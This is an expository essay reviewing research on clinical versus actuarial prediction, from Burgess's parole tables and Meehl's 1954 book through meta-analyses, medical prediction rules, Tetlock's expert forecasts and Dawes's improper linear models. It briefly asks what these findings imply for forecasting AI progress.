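# Clinical versus actuarial prediction, and what it implies for forecasting AI

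## What clinical and actuarial prediction are

Clinical and actuarial prediction are two ways of using evidence about a case to forecast how it will turn out. In clinical prediction, a person considers the evidence and reaches a conclusion in their head. In actuarial prediction, the conclusion comes from a table or equation built from records of past cases. Researchers have compared the two since the 1920s, on questions such as whether a prisoner will break parole or how well a student will do in the first year of college. The American psychologist Paul Meehl made the comparison famous with a 1954 book, and most later studies have supported his conclusion that the tables and equations do at least as well as the experts.

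Clinical prediction is prediction by informal judgment, whether or not the person judging is a clinician. A parole board that discusses a file and votes is making a clinical prediction, and so is a dean who reads an application and has a good feeling about it. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) contrasts this with mechanical prediction, which uses a fixed procedure that always gives the same output for the same inputs, such as an equation or a cut-off on one test score. Actuarial prediction is mechanical prediction based on recorded past frequencies or a fitted equation. Other mechanical procedures use no statistics at all. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives the example of a tax credit granted according to fixed thresholds of income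 and expenses.

### Gathering evidence and combining it

Meehl separated the kind of data from the way the data are combined, and his question concerns only the combining. People often misread the dispute as one about tests versus interviews, or numbers versus impressions. A psychologist who looks at a sheet of test scores and forms an impression of the patient is making a clinical prediction, even though the scores are numerical. A clerk who codes a nurse's note that the patient was "withdrawn" and enters the code in a formula is making a mechanical one. Grove and Meehl describe a scale that a researcher named Wittman published in 1941 to forecast how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its 30 variables included a psychiatrist's opinion as to whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character, and the scale used this subjective judgment in the same way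 as the other variables.

One of the studies in Meehl's book, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, shows that judges can observe useful information and still fail to combine it into a valid prediction. Skilled judges read records of first interviews and rated each case on several fairly complex factors. A crude formula that combined those ratings predicted the outcome moderately well. The same judges also made their own overall predictions from the interviews, but these had no validity, and the judges did not agree with one another.

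The question is which way of combining a fixed body of evidence about a person more often picks the right outcome from a short list. Recht stresses that this question is narrow. Meehl thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions, and somebody still has to observe the patient and record what they see. Within those limits, though, it is hard to avoid choosing between the methods. Many practitioners say that they use both and that the two complement each other. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of an applicant to dental school. The equation predicts that he will do well, and the dean's committee, reading the same file, predicts that he will do badly. The school must admit him or reject him, so it cannot follow both predictions.

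### Parole, college grades and Meehl's book

Grove and Meehl know of no earlier comparison than the one the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess published in 1928. Burgess studied the files of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons, 1,000 from each, to see what distinguished those who violated parole. *American Studies in the Prediction of Recidivism* (Monachesi, 1950) describes his method. Burgess took 21 factors from the files, such as work history, marital status and criminal record, and compared the violation rate in each category with the average for the prison. At Joliet prison, 28.4% of all the men violated parole, but only 12.2% of those with a record of regular work did, so regular work earned a man one point. Men with no work record, 44.4% of whom violated parole, got no point for work. Every factor counted equally, and a man's score was his total number of points. Of the 68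 Joliet men who scored 16 or more, one violated parole, compared with 19 of the 25 who scored four or fewer.

This required little insight into criminals. In *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, Burgess (1936) remarked that the statistics bore out common sense in almost every case. Illinois began using such tables in 1933, and its parole board received a statement of the odds for each man it considered.

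Prison psychiatrists had also judged the men as likely to violate, unlikely to violate, or doubtful. Meehl's book and Recht both describe two psychiatrists, while Grove and Meehl describe three, and hit rates are available for two. Accounts of Burgess's own hit rates also differ, because a score becomes a yes-or-no forecast only once somebody chooses the number of points that separates good risks from bad ones. With the Joliet counts that Monachesi reprints, a cutoff of seven points yields the figures in Meehl's book, and a cutoff of ten yields Recht's.

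| Forecaster | Correct when forecasting success | Correct when forecasting violation |
|---|---|---|
| One psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| The other psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score, seven points or more counted as a good risk | 76% | 69% |
| Burgess's score, ten points or more counted as a good risk | 86% | 51% |

With the line at ten, the score matches or beats both psychiatrists in both columns. With the line at seven, it does somewhat worse on the successes and far better on the violations. The psychiatrists also had the advantage that they could leave out doubtful men, while the score covered everybody. However, Burgess assigned the points using the same men whose outcomes he then "predicted", which makes any rule look more accurate than it is. Grove and Meehl consider this effect negligible here because the sample was large and Burgess did not try to find the best weights.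 They are probably right, given how crude the tally was.

A study of college grades that the psychologist Theodore Sarbin published in 1943 avoided that weakness. Its subjects were 162 freshmen who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk put each student's high school rank and college aptitude test score into an equation derived from an earlier sample. Five counselors, four of them with doctorates, forecast the same students' grades. They had the clerk's two numbers as well as further test results, a vocational interest inventory, a personality inventory, an eight-page form the student had filled in, another interviewer's notes, and an interview of their own.

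For the 89 women, the counselors' forecasts correlated 0.69 with first-term grades, and the equation's correlated 0.70. For the 73 men, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.45. Meehl's book reports no significant difference between the methods, but Grove and Meehl, four decades later, call the difference among the men significant. With so few men, the earlier conclusion seems safer. Either way, the counselors' extra material and their interviews with every student gave them no measurable advantage over the equation.

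Meehl had worked through the problem in a 1947 lecture series. He struggled to find a publisher for his book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In it he collected the comparisons then in print, including those by Burgess and Sarbin, and discussed at length whether the comparison made sense at all.

### Can a group's record say anything about one person?

In the 1940s, psychologists still disagreed about whether statistics on a group could be used to predict what one person would do. Gordon Allport, a leading psychologist of personality, attacked the idea in 1942. He held that "psychological causation is always personal and never actuarial" (quoted by Recht from Meehl's book). If 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, Allport argued, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of offending again. The pattern of his own life makes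 him either certain to do it or certain not to, and anyone who knew all the causes could predict which, barring accidents.

The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered the medical version of this complaint ten years later. If each patient is unique, he wrote, "the bottom falls out of the clinical approach as well as the statistical." A doctor prefers one treatment to another because of what happened to earlier patients, whether two or three or twenty. On this view, the doctor also reasons from frequencies, but from fewer cases and from memory.

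Meehl agreed with Allport that cases are unique, but his own view was closer to Hill's. Allport's argument applies to a forecaster who knows all the causes, and parole boards don't. For anyone without that knowledge, frequencies are the best available guide, even for a decision made only once. Grove and Meehl give the example of a prisoner whom a mad dictator forces to play Russian roulette once, with a choice of two revolvers. One has five live rounds in six chambers and the other has one. There is no series of trials to average over, but the prisoner should obviously still choose the revolver with one round. If a clinician objects that a particular case differs from those in the table, Meehl's reply was to count how often the clinician had been right when saying so.

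A real difficulty, which Grove and Meehl concede, is that a person belongs to many groups at once. Statisticians call the group from which a forecaster takes the frequency the reference class, and each reference class gives its own probability. Grove and Meehl use Meehl himself, then 75, as the example. The death rate for white men of his age gives one probability that he will die within the year.Accounting for his damaged heart valve raises the figure, and accounting for his daily five-mile walk lowers it again. Each figure is a correct frequency for its own class. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised taking the narrowest class that still holds enough cases for a stable frequency, but stability comes in degrees, so the advice doesn't say where to stop. Narrow classes also run out of members quickly. Ten yes-or-no factors define 1,024 subgroups, and Burgess's 21 would define more than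 two million, for 3,000 men. Burgess avoided this problem by adding up points, but his method could not account for a fact too rare to be among the 21 factors, such as the broken leg that keeps a regular filmgoer at home.

### How to score a forecast

The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of forecasts that come true. It means little without the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in the group to which the forecaster has assigned the case. With the cutoff at ten points, Burgess's score classifies 72% of the Joliet men correctly. But only 28.4% of the men violated parole, so a forecaster who expected every man to succeed would also have been right about 72% of the time.

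Correlation suits outcomes that come in degrees, such as grades. It measures how closely forecasts and outcomes rise and fall together, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect one (or −1 if they move in opposite directions). Its square is the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts account for. For the men in Sarbin's study, the equation accounted for about 20% of the variation in grades and the counselors' forecasts for about 12%.

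The area under the curve measures how well a score separates violators from non-violators without requiring a single cutoff. The curve plots the share of violators the score catches against the share of non-violators it wrongly flags, as the cutoff moves from one end of the scale to the other. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen violator has a riskier score than a randomly chosen non-violator, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect ranking. The Joliet table has an area of about 0.79, while the lazy forecaster, who cannot rank anybody, gets 0.5 and so no longer looks as good as Burgess.

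That area measures discrimination, or how well forecasts rank cases by risk. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a table is well calibrated, about 34 in every 100 men it assigns a 34% risk will violate parole. Forecasts can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A forecaster who gave every Joliet man a risk of 28.4% would be perfectly calibrated for the group but have no discrimination. Halving every figure in Burgess's table would leave the ranking of the men unchanged but make the forecasts badly calibrated.

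Any of these measures can mislead if the forecaster computes it on the cases that produced the rule. Burgess's table is perfectly calibrated for the Joliet men he studied, because its percentages are their actual outcomes. Cross-validation means testing the rule on cases not used to build it, as Sarbin did by taking his equation from an earlier sample. The crude formula built on the judges' interview ratings correlated 0.62 with the outcome in the cases used to build it, but 0.52 in 47 new ones. Parole researchers saw the need for cross-validation early. Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, split 1,192 Minnesota cases into an "operating" group of 597 and a "control" group of 595 and tabulated the results for each.

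### The question for AI

People who forecast artificial intelligence now face a version of Meehl's question. Some use a trend model, which extends a curve through past measurements of AI progress into the future with little or no account of causes. Others study the systems themselves, for instance through mechanistic interpretability, which is research into the computations inside a trained neural network. When the two disagree, should someone who understands a network's internals carry more weight than someone who extrapolates the trend?

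## What the comparisons between clinicians and formulas found

Meehl's 1954 book covered roughly 20 comparisons, including Burgess's and Sarbin's. He scored one for the clinicians, a 1953 study by Hovey and Stauffacher, and in all the others the formula did at least as well. Grove and Meehl later withdrew that score because the study's test statistics were too high and the result should have counted as a tie. The book alarmed clinical psychologists, and a rush of new comparisons followed. In *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957), Meehl counted 27 comparisons. The formula was more accurate in 17, and the two methods were about equal in the other 10.

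Some of the gaps were very wide. Wittman's electroshock scale competed with the hospital's psychiatrists, who made their forecasts at a staff conference before treatment began. Grove and Meehl took these results from a graph in Wittman's paper:

| How the patient turned out | Psychiatrists' hit rate | Scale's hit rate | Number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 49% | 85% | 139 |
| Slight improvement | 34% | 46% | 31 |
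| Moderate improvement | 36% | 75% | 51 |
| Great improvement | 41% | 86% | 66 |
| Full remission | 52% | 90% | 56 |

Over all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%. The psychiatrists probably had some unfair advantage, because hospital staff also rated the outcomes and may have known the forecasts. Wittman had chosen the scale's weights from earlier research, without fitting them to these patients.

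A tally like Meehl's counts a study of 50 patients the same as a study of 5,000, and it doesn't show how much more accurate the better method was. A small study can also be counted as a tie because it has too few cases to detect a difference.

### How Grove and his colleagues measured the gap

William Grove and four colleagues addressed some of these problems in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) whose method and early results Grove and Meehl had described in 1996. The team found 136 English-language studies since the 1920s of forecasts about health or human behavior that reported the accuracy of at least one human forecast and one mechanical one. These studies contained 617 comparisons. The judges ranged from people without a college education to highly trained medical specialists, and the outcomes included diagnoses, success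 in training, parole violations and the bankruptcy of firms.

Both methods had to make forecasts about the same people, and the rule could not use any information the clinicians lacked. In most studies the clinicians had more information than the rule. The team left out comparisons in which clinicians could decline to judge doubtful cases while the rule had to make a forecast for everyone, as happened in Burgess's study. They also left out studies that reported no significant difference between the methods but gave no accuracy figures. That last exclusion probably removed some ties, so the share of ties in the review may be a little low.

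The team then had to put hit rates and correlations on one scale. The usual transformation for a hit rate *p* is arcsin √*p*, and for a correlation *r* it is Fisher's *z*, which equals ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)]. The effect size is the rule's transformed accuracy minus the clinicians', so a positive number means the rule was more accurate. Suppose the clinicians are right 50% of the time and the rule 60%. The transformed values are 0.785 and 0.886, so the effect size is about 0.10. Correlations of 0.50 for the clinicians and 0.57 for the rule give almost the same effect size. Many studies contained several comparisons, so the team used the median for each study. Otherwise, one study that tried dozens of formulas could have outweighed the rest.

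Grove and his colleagues counted a study as a win for one side if the effect size was at least 0.1, and as a tie if it was smaller. This threshold was somewhat arbitrary. When hit rates are near 50%, it corresponds to a difference of nine or ten percentage points. When clinicians are already right 90% of the time, a rule needs a lead of only about five points to win. Some of the ties therefore involved differences that would matter in practice. If a parole board is right half the time and a rule is right 58% of the time, the study counts as a tie, but a board that decides 1,000 cases a year would make 80 more mistakes than the rule.

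Of the 136 studies, 63 favored mechanical prediction, 65 were ties and 8 favored the clinicians. (The 1996 preview had 64, 64 and 8.) If the methods were equally accurate, the clinicians should have won about 35 of the 71 studies that had a winner, and the chance of their winning eight or fewer would be less than one in a billion. Formulas usually match or beat experts, but they don't usually beat them by a wide margin, since nearly half the studies were ties.

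*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir et al., 2006) reached a similar result from 67 studies published over 56 years. Statistical methods were somewhat more accurate than clinicians overall, and 13% more accurate in the most stringent sample, which supplied 48 of the 92 effect sizes. If that is a proportional gain, a formula would get about 68 cases right where clinicians get 60. The two reviews draw on much of the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had covered separate studies.

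### What extra knowledge of the case was worth

The 2000 review's results on extra information matter most to anyone who hopes that knowing a case in depth will beat a rule. Grove and his colleagues compared studies in which the clinicians had more data than the rule with studies in which both had the same data. The rule's lead was 0.10 in one group and 0.11 in the other, so the extra data made practically no difference to how the clinicians did against the rule.

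The rule's lead over clinicians was larger in studies where the clinicians had interview data (0.224) than in the rest (0.070). If clinicians are right half the time, a lead of 0.224 means the rule is right 72% of the time, and a lead of 0.070 means it is right 57% of the time. These figures don't prove that interviewing somebody makes a forecaster worse, because interviews were not assigned at random and the studies that used them may have dealt with outcomes that clinicians find especially hard to forecast. But if meeting the person gave clinicians a large general advantage, we would expect to see some sign of it here.

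Experience made no significant difference to the gap either, and Grove and Meehl found the same for years of professional training.

In seven of the eight studies that the clinicians won, they had more data than the rule, which hints that case-specific knowledge helps. The hint is weak, because clinicians had more data in most of the 136 studies. If they had more data in 60% of all the studies, for example, luck alone would produce seven or more out of eight about one time in ten.

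Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where clinicians could usefully specialize, but the eight studies did not cluster in one field or profession and had no other obvious feature in common. They attributed these results to sampling error combined with the clinicians' extra information. They admit that someone who trusts informal judgment could instead conclude that clinicians have real skill in a few areas. Repeating the eight studies would be the obvious way to find out, since real skill, unlike luck, should show up again.

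Ægisdóttir and colleagues are slightly more open to such exceptions. In their sample, the relative accuracy of clinicians and formulas varied with the type of prediction, where researchers gathered the data, the kind of formula, and the amount of information available to each. Still, both reviews found that formulas were more accurate on average.

### Holt's complaint about unfair contests

The psychologist Robert Holt, who defended clinical judgment for decades, thought many of these comparisons were unfair to the clinicians. In *Clinical and Statistical Prediction* (1958), he pointed out that the people who build a formula first study which facts were associated with the outcome in earlier cases. The clinicians often had to forecast an outcome they had never studied, such as grades in a particular course, from material that somebody else had chosen. Holt called this "naive" clinical prediction.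 He wanted studies of "sophisticated" clinical prediction, in which the clinicians would first analyze what the outcome depended on and work through cases with known results.

Grove, working with Meehl and with later colleagues, answered part of this. The clinicians had at least as much information as the rule in every study, and experienced clinicians did no better against it than novices. Some of the tasks were also familiar to the clinicians. Wittman's psychiatrists predicted how patients at their own hospital would respond to a treatment given there, and they still did much worse than the rule.

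Holt's point about preparation still holds, though, because experience is not the same as practice with known results. A psychiatrist can work for 30 years without learning which of his forecasts came true. Grove and Meehl reply that this is easy to fix. A clinic makes predictions every day, so a trainee or a clerk could tally the hits and misses for a few hundred cases. Until clinicians have such a record, Grove and Meehl say, they have no right to claim that they beat the formula. They add that the best clinician in a study may have been the luckiest, and should have to repeat the performance on new cases. These demands are reasonable, but they concern who has to produce the evidence. The averages in the reviews do not show how well clinicians would do after the training Holt wanted.

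### Doctors and medical prediction rules

In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout generalize from the evidence to what they call the Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling. They claim that on problems of social prediction, statistical rules are at least as reliable as human experts with the same evidence, and typically more reliable. One of their examples is a formula that accounts for 83% of the variation in auction prices of mature Bordeaux wines and predicts those prices better than expert tasters. The rule fits medical diagnosis much less well.

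Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, looked at 31 studies of 13 conditions, including blood clots, appendicitis and broken ankles. The studies contained 46 comparisons between a rule and doctors' judgment of the same patients. The reviewers measured the share of patients each method cleared (classified as not having the disease) and the share of cleared patients who had the disease after all. A good method clears many patients, perhaps saving them further tests, and few of those it clears have the disease.

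In 36 of the 46 comparisons, the rules and the doctors missed similar proportions of cases. The rules missed more cases in eight comparisons and fewer in only two, and in both of those they also cleared fewer patients.

The review also reports separately on the 41 comparisons in which the doctors had not seen the rule's result. The two methods were equal on both measures in 16 of these. The rule did better on one measure and no worse on the other in seven, and the doctors did so in 14. In the remaining four, each method did better on one measure. But "equal" means only that the difference was not statistically significant, and some of the studies were tiny. One had 18 patients, three of whom had a broken ankle.

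Sanders and her colleagues think that most of the differences come from thresholds. A study of sore throats in 587 children shows how much depends on where the rule draws the line:

| Method | Children cleared | Cleared children who had a streptococcal infection |
|---|---|---|
| Rule with a cutoff of 0 | 3% | 12% |
| Doctors | 48% | 22% |
| Same rule with a cutoff of 3 | 91% | 35% |

Moving from the lower cutoff to the higher one makes the rule look reckless instead of cautious, although its ranking of the children doesn't change. The result of a comparison at a single cutoff therefore depends as much on which cutoff the designers chose as on how well the rule separates sick children from healthy ones.

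Differences in threshold can't explain every gap between doctors and formulas. In a study of 405 outpatients with suspected deep vein clots, doctors detected 76% of the clots and a widely used score detected 62%. The doctors also correctly cleared 89% of the patients without a clot, compared with 72% for the score. The score did worse on both measures at the cutoff used, and the choice of cutoff can't account for that, because moving it would improve one rate but worsen the other.

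The quality of this evidence is poor. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two of the four areas they checked. Some flaws favor the rules, because researchers often calculated a rule's score afterwards from patient records and may have known by then who was ill. Other flaws favor the doctors. In one study of 647 ankle and foot injuries, doctors would have spared 62% of patients an X-ray and a standard set of rules would have spared 24%, with very few missed fractures either way. But the doctors probably knew that every patient would get an X-ray regardless, so they risked nothing by judging one unnecessary. In a French randomized trial, where doctors' decisions determined who was X-rayed, they X-rayed 99.6% of patients when using their own judgment, compared with 79% when they applied the rules.

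Prognosis is closer to forecasting than diagnosis, which is about what is wrong with a patient now. The main review of prognosis is *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), which covers 41 studies that compared a prognostic model directly with clinicians. The median area under the curve was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the clinicians, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.62 to 0.81 for both. Of 124 comparisons of discrimination, 58 showed no significant difference, 31 favored the models and 35 favored the clinicians. These comparisons came from only 29 studies, so they are far from being 124 independent tests.

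The models were better calibrated, though only four of the studies compared calibration directly. Clinicians could tell who was at greater risk about as well as a model could, but were worse at estimating how great the risk was. This too is tentative, because 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias.

*Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (2026) found no significant difference in calibration between clinical judgment and five early warning scores, which turn vital signs and similar measurements into points. This is little evidence that clinicians' own probabilities are well calibrated, because the researchers entered the clinical judgments in a logistic regression, a standard equation for turning a score into a probability. Much of the calibration came from fitting that equation to the recorded outcomes.

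### How both sets of results can be right

Ties are common in both literatures, and researchers count them differently. They make up 48% of the studies in Grove's review and 47% of the comparisons of discrimination in the review by Colunga-Lozano and colleagues. Grove and Meehl think a tie should count in the formula's favor because the formula is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Sanders and her colleagues wanted to know whether rules improve on doctors, so for them a tie means the rule has shown no benefit. An emergency doctor has to examine the patient anyway, so a rule that only matches the doctor saves little.

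Grove and Meehl concede that using a formula is sometimes more expensive than using a clinician. In 1996, an automated report on a standard personality test cost about $30, while a psychologist paid $30 an hour could interpret the same test in 10 to 40 minutes, at a cost of $5 to $20.

Among the studies that did have a winner, mechanical prediction won by 63 to 8 in Grove's review, whereas the models lost slightly, by 31 to 35, in the medical one. The choice of measure may explain part of this difference. Unlike the area under the curve, a hit rate depends on where the forecaster draws the line between yes and no. A doctor who ranks patients well but exaggerates everybody's risk will have a good area under the curve but, with a fixed cutoff, a poor hit rate. If clinicians' main weakness is calibration, we would therefore expect them to lose many contests on hit rates and still tie on discrimination.

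Sanders and colleagues also required external validation, a stricter form of cross-validation in which a rule is tested on patients from a different time, place or setting from those used to build it. Grove and Meehl mention no such requirement for their studies. They argue that a formula with a 20% lead over clinicians could lose half that lead in a new clinic and still do better. This argument is sound when the lead is wide, but if a medical rule is only slightly more accurate than the doctors in the hospital that developed it, even a small loss of accuracy elsewhere will put it behind them.

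Many medical rules have had little or poor testing of this kind. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with acute on chronic liver failure* (2026) identified 75 models, and the great majority of the external validations did not report calibration. The models also tended to do worse the further ahead they forecast. *Prediction Models for Periprosthetic Joint Infection* (2026), on infections around artificial joints, covers 34 studies with the same gaps. It warns against choosing the best approach by comparing discrimination figures across studies, because those figures depend heavily on the patients and on how each study defines an infection.

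Prediction models in Meehl's own field are not much better. *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes*, a review of models for patients with mood, anxiety or psychotic disorders, found 28 studies, most of them at high risk of bias. Only two raised little concern about either bias or practical relevance. None of these three reviews was designed to compare the models with clinicians, but they do show that the formula in a medical comparison is often weaker than the word "formula" suggests.

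The human competitors may also be stronger. An emergency doctor who suspects a clot usually learns from a scan the same day whether it is there, while a prison psychiatrist may never learn what happened to a parolee. The notebook entry *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* compares Meehl's literature with research suggesting that people often judge well when problems come to them in their natural form, and describes the two as hard to reconcile. Quick feedback is one possible reason for the difference.

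The research design also gave the doctors some help. In 33 of the 46 comparisons in Sanders's review, they collected their findings in a structured way, which could include the items that the rule used, though they still combined the evidence in their heads.

Selective publication is harder to assess. After 1954, a study in which clinicians beat the formula would have been news, and many psychologists would have been glad to publish one, so it seems unlikely that dozens of such results stayed unpublished. In medicine, the researchers who test a rule are often the ones who developed it, so they have some reason to hope it works. That should inflate the rules' results, so it can't explain why the doctors do so well. More likely explanations are the strength of the particular rule, the measure used, and how much practice with feedback the experts have had.

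### Political experts and simple extrapolation

All of these rules predicted outcomes for individual patients, students or prisoners, and most came from the records of many similar people. Someone who forecasts a country's economy or a technology doesn't have that many similar cases to draw on. The closest precedent is a study that the psychologist Philip Tetlock published in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*.

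Collins describes the design of Tetlock's study in *Expert Political judgment*. Over almost 20 years, Tetlock asked experts about political and economic events with three possible outcomes. For example, a government might lose strength at the next election, keep its position or gain strength, or a country's growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. Tetlock then waited to see which outcome occurred.

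The experts made some 28,000 predictions. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than simple algorithms that always predicted more of the same, according to *About this Issue*, Cato Unbound's introduction to a debate about the study. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that more sophisticated statistical models did far better than the experts. These were autoregressive distributed lag models, which forecast a quantity from its own recent values and those of related quantities.

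Although the average expert did not beat extrapolation, the experts' accuracy varied with how they used their knowledge. Tetlock divided them into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who draw on many small and sometimes conflicting pieces of information. The foxes had better calibration and discrimination.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Tetlock is too hard on the experts. Tetlock avoided questions that specialists would find too easy, and Caplan argues that the experts would have done much better relative to random guessing if Tetlock had included some. This is a good reason not to call the experts ignorant, but it is a weaker defense of them in the comparison with algorithms, which had to answer the same hard questions.

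Tetlock's finding that crude rules beat experts is encouraging for people who extend trend lines, but the kind of trend matters. In his study, "more of the same" often meant that a government would stay in power or that growth would remain in its usual range. Such forecasts are often right because political affairs usually change slowly. Extending a steeply rising curve means forecasting a large change, so the finding may not apply there.

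Later work by Tetlock and others showed that people can forecast such events quite well under better conditions. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes a contest run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, with more than 200 questions on subjects such as oil prices and clashes in the East China Sea. The organizers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) and so penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If an event happens, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 and a forecast of 0.2 scores 0.64.

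The Good Judgment Project won its forecasting tournament. Its best algorithms for pooling many people's forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of all daily forecasts, and they beat the simple average of a control group. People supplied the probabilities, but a fixed procedure combined them, so the final forecast was partly mechanical. The 86.2% can't be compared with Tetlock's earlier result without a benchmark, because the same question counts again each day it stays open, and a rule that always predicted no change would also have been on the right side of 50% in many of the daily forecasts.

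## Why a simple formula can beat someone who knows more

In most of the studies that Grove and his colleagues reviewed, the clinicians had all the information the rule used and more, yet they seldom did better than the rule. This is probably because of how people use information. There seem to be several causes, and the easiest to measure is inconsistency. A person who reads the same file twice often reaches two different conclusions.

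### Inconsistent judgment

Psychologists study inconsistency with the lens model, which grew out of the work of Egon Brunswik. The model treats the outcome of a case and the judge's forecast of it as two separate functions of the same cues, meaning the items of evidence in the file. A researcher collects many cases and fits two linear equations, each of which multiplies every cue by a weight and adds up the results. One equation predicts the outcome from the cues, and the other predicts the judge's forecast. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, use the standard formula that connects these equations to the judge's accuracy:

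*r* = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

The table defines the terms and gives each one a value for an imaginary judge.

| Term | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *R*ₑ | How well the best linear equation predicts the outcome (a correlation) | 0.70 |
| *R*ₛ | How well a linear equation predicts the judge's own forecasts, a rough measure of consistency | 0.75 |
| *G* | The correlation between the two equations' predictions, which shows how well the judge's weights match the right ones | 0.90 |
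| *C* | The correlation between the parts of the outcome and of the judge's forecast that the two equations leave unexplained | 0.05 |
| *r* | The judge's accuracy, as a correlation between forecasts and outcomes | about 0.50 |

The first half of the formula comes to 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.75, or about 0.47. The second half adds 0.05 × 0.71 × 0.66, or about 0.02, so the judge's accuracy is about 0.50. Suppose we replace the judge with the equation that predicts the judge's forecasts. It applies the judge's own weights the same way every time, so *R*ₛ becomes 1, the second half of the formula disappears, and accuracy rises to *G* · *R*ₑ, or 0.63. This equation uses no data on how any case turned out. The best linear rule, whose weights come from real outcomes, reaches 0.70.

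Deep knowledge of a case would raise *C*. If the judge notices something important that the rule leaves out, or sees that two cues matter only in combination, the judge's forecasts will depart from the linear equation in the same cases where the outcomes do. But this judge would need a *C* above about 0.48 to beat the best rule, because (0.70 − 0.4725) ÷ 0.4724 = 0.48, and about 0.33 just to match the equation that imitates the judge. A *C* of 0.48 is hard to reach because the judge's departures from the equation would have to account for 23% of the variation that the best rule can't explain, and those departures include random inconsistency as well as any real insight.

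The average judge falls far short of that figure. Karelaia and Hogarth pooled 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments, and found an average *C* of 0.05. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and the formula implies that equations imitating them would have averaged 0.64. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) found that correcting such studies for measurement error and similar flaws makes the imitating equations look even better.

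Experts had some useful knowledge that the linear rule missed. Their average *C* was 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices. Putting the experts' averages into the formula (*R*ₑ 0.74, *R*ₛ 0.83, *G* 0.68) gives a rough accuracy of 0.48 for an expert and 0.50 for the equation that imitates the expert. The extra knowledge almost makes up for the expert's inconsistency, but the best linear rule still reaches 0.74. These averages come from many different tasks, and the experts' tasks were less predictable than the novices', so the exercise can't show how any particular expert would do.

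*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) compared judges with equations fitted to their own judgments, on a task that should have suited experts. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using the patient's 11 scores from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Meehl, who collected the data, had chosen this problem because psychologists who used the MMPI believed that the pattern of the scores mattered and that simply adding them up would work badly.

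The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the patients' diagnoses, and the typical equation fitted to a psychologist's ratings correlated 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 equations were more accurate than the psychologist they were modeled on. When Goldberg built the equations from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

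The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.35, better than an equation that imitated one psychologist. An equation fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging cancels random error, as an equation does, but it also keeps any valid insight the psychologists share. Their *C* rose from 0.08 individually to 0.13 as a group, so their ratings contained a little knowledge that no linear equation captured. Even so, a formula that added three of the 11 scores and subtracted two others did better than the group average, at 0.44, and better than the best psychologist, at 0.39.

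### Why the exact weights hardly matter

Goldberg's result seems to show that the psychologists had a good policy and applied it unreliably. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, pointed out another possible explanation, which is that any consistent equation would have beaten them, whether or not it used their weights.

To find out, Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan built 10,000 equations with random weights for each of five data sets. They fixed only the direction of each cue, so that a higher test score always counted in a student's favor. They also put all the cues on a common scale and gave each the same weight. The table shows the average correlation between forecasts and outcomes. The last column is for weights fitted to actual outcomes and tested by cross-validation.

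| Task | Judges | Equations imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year graduate grades, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
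| Artificial values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not reported |

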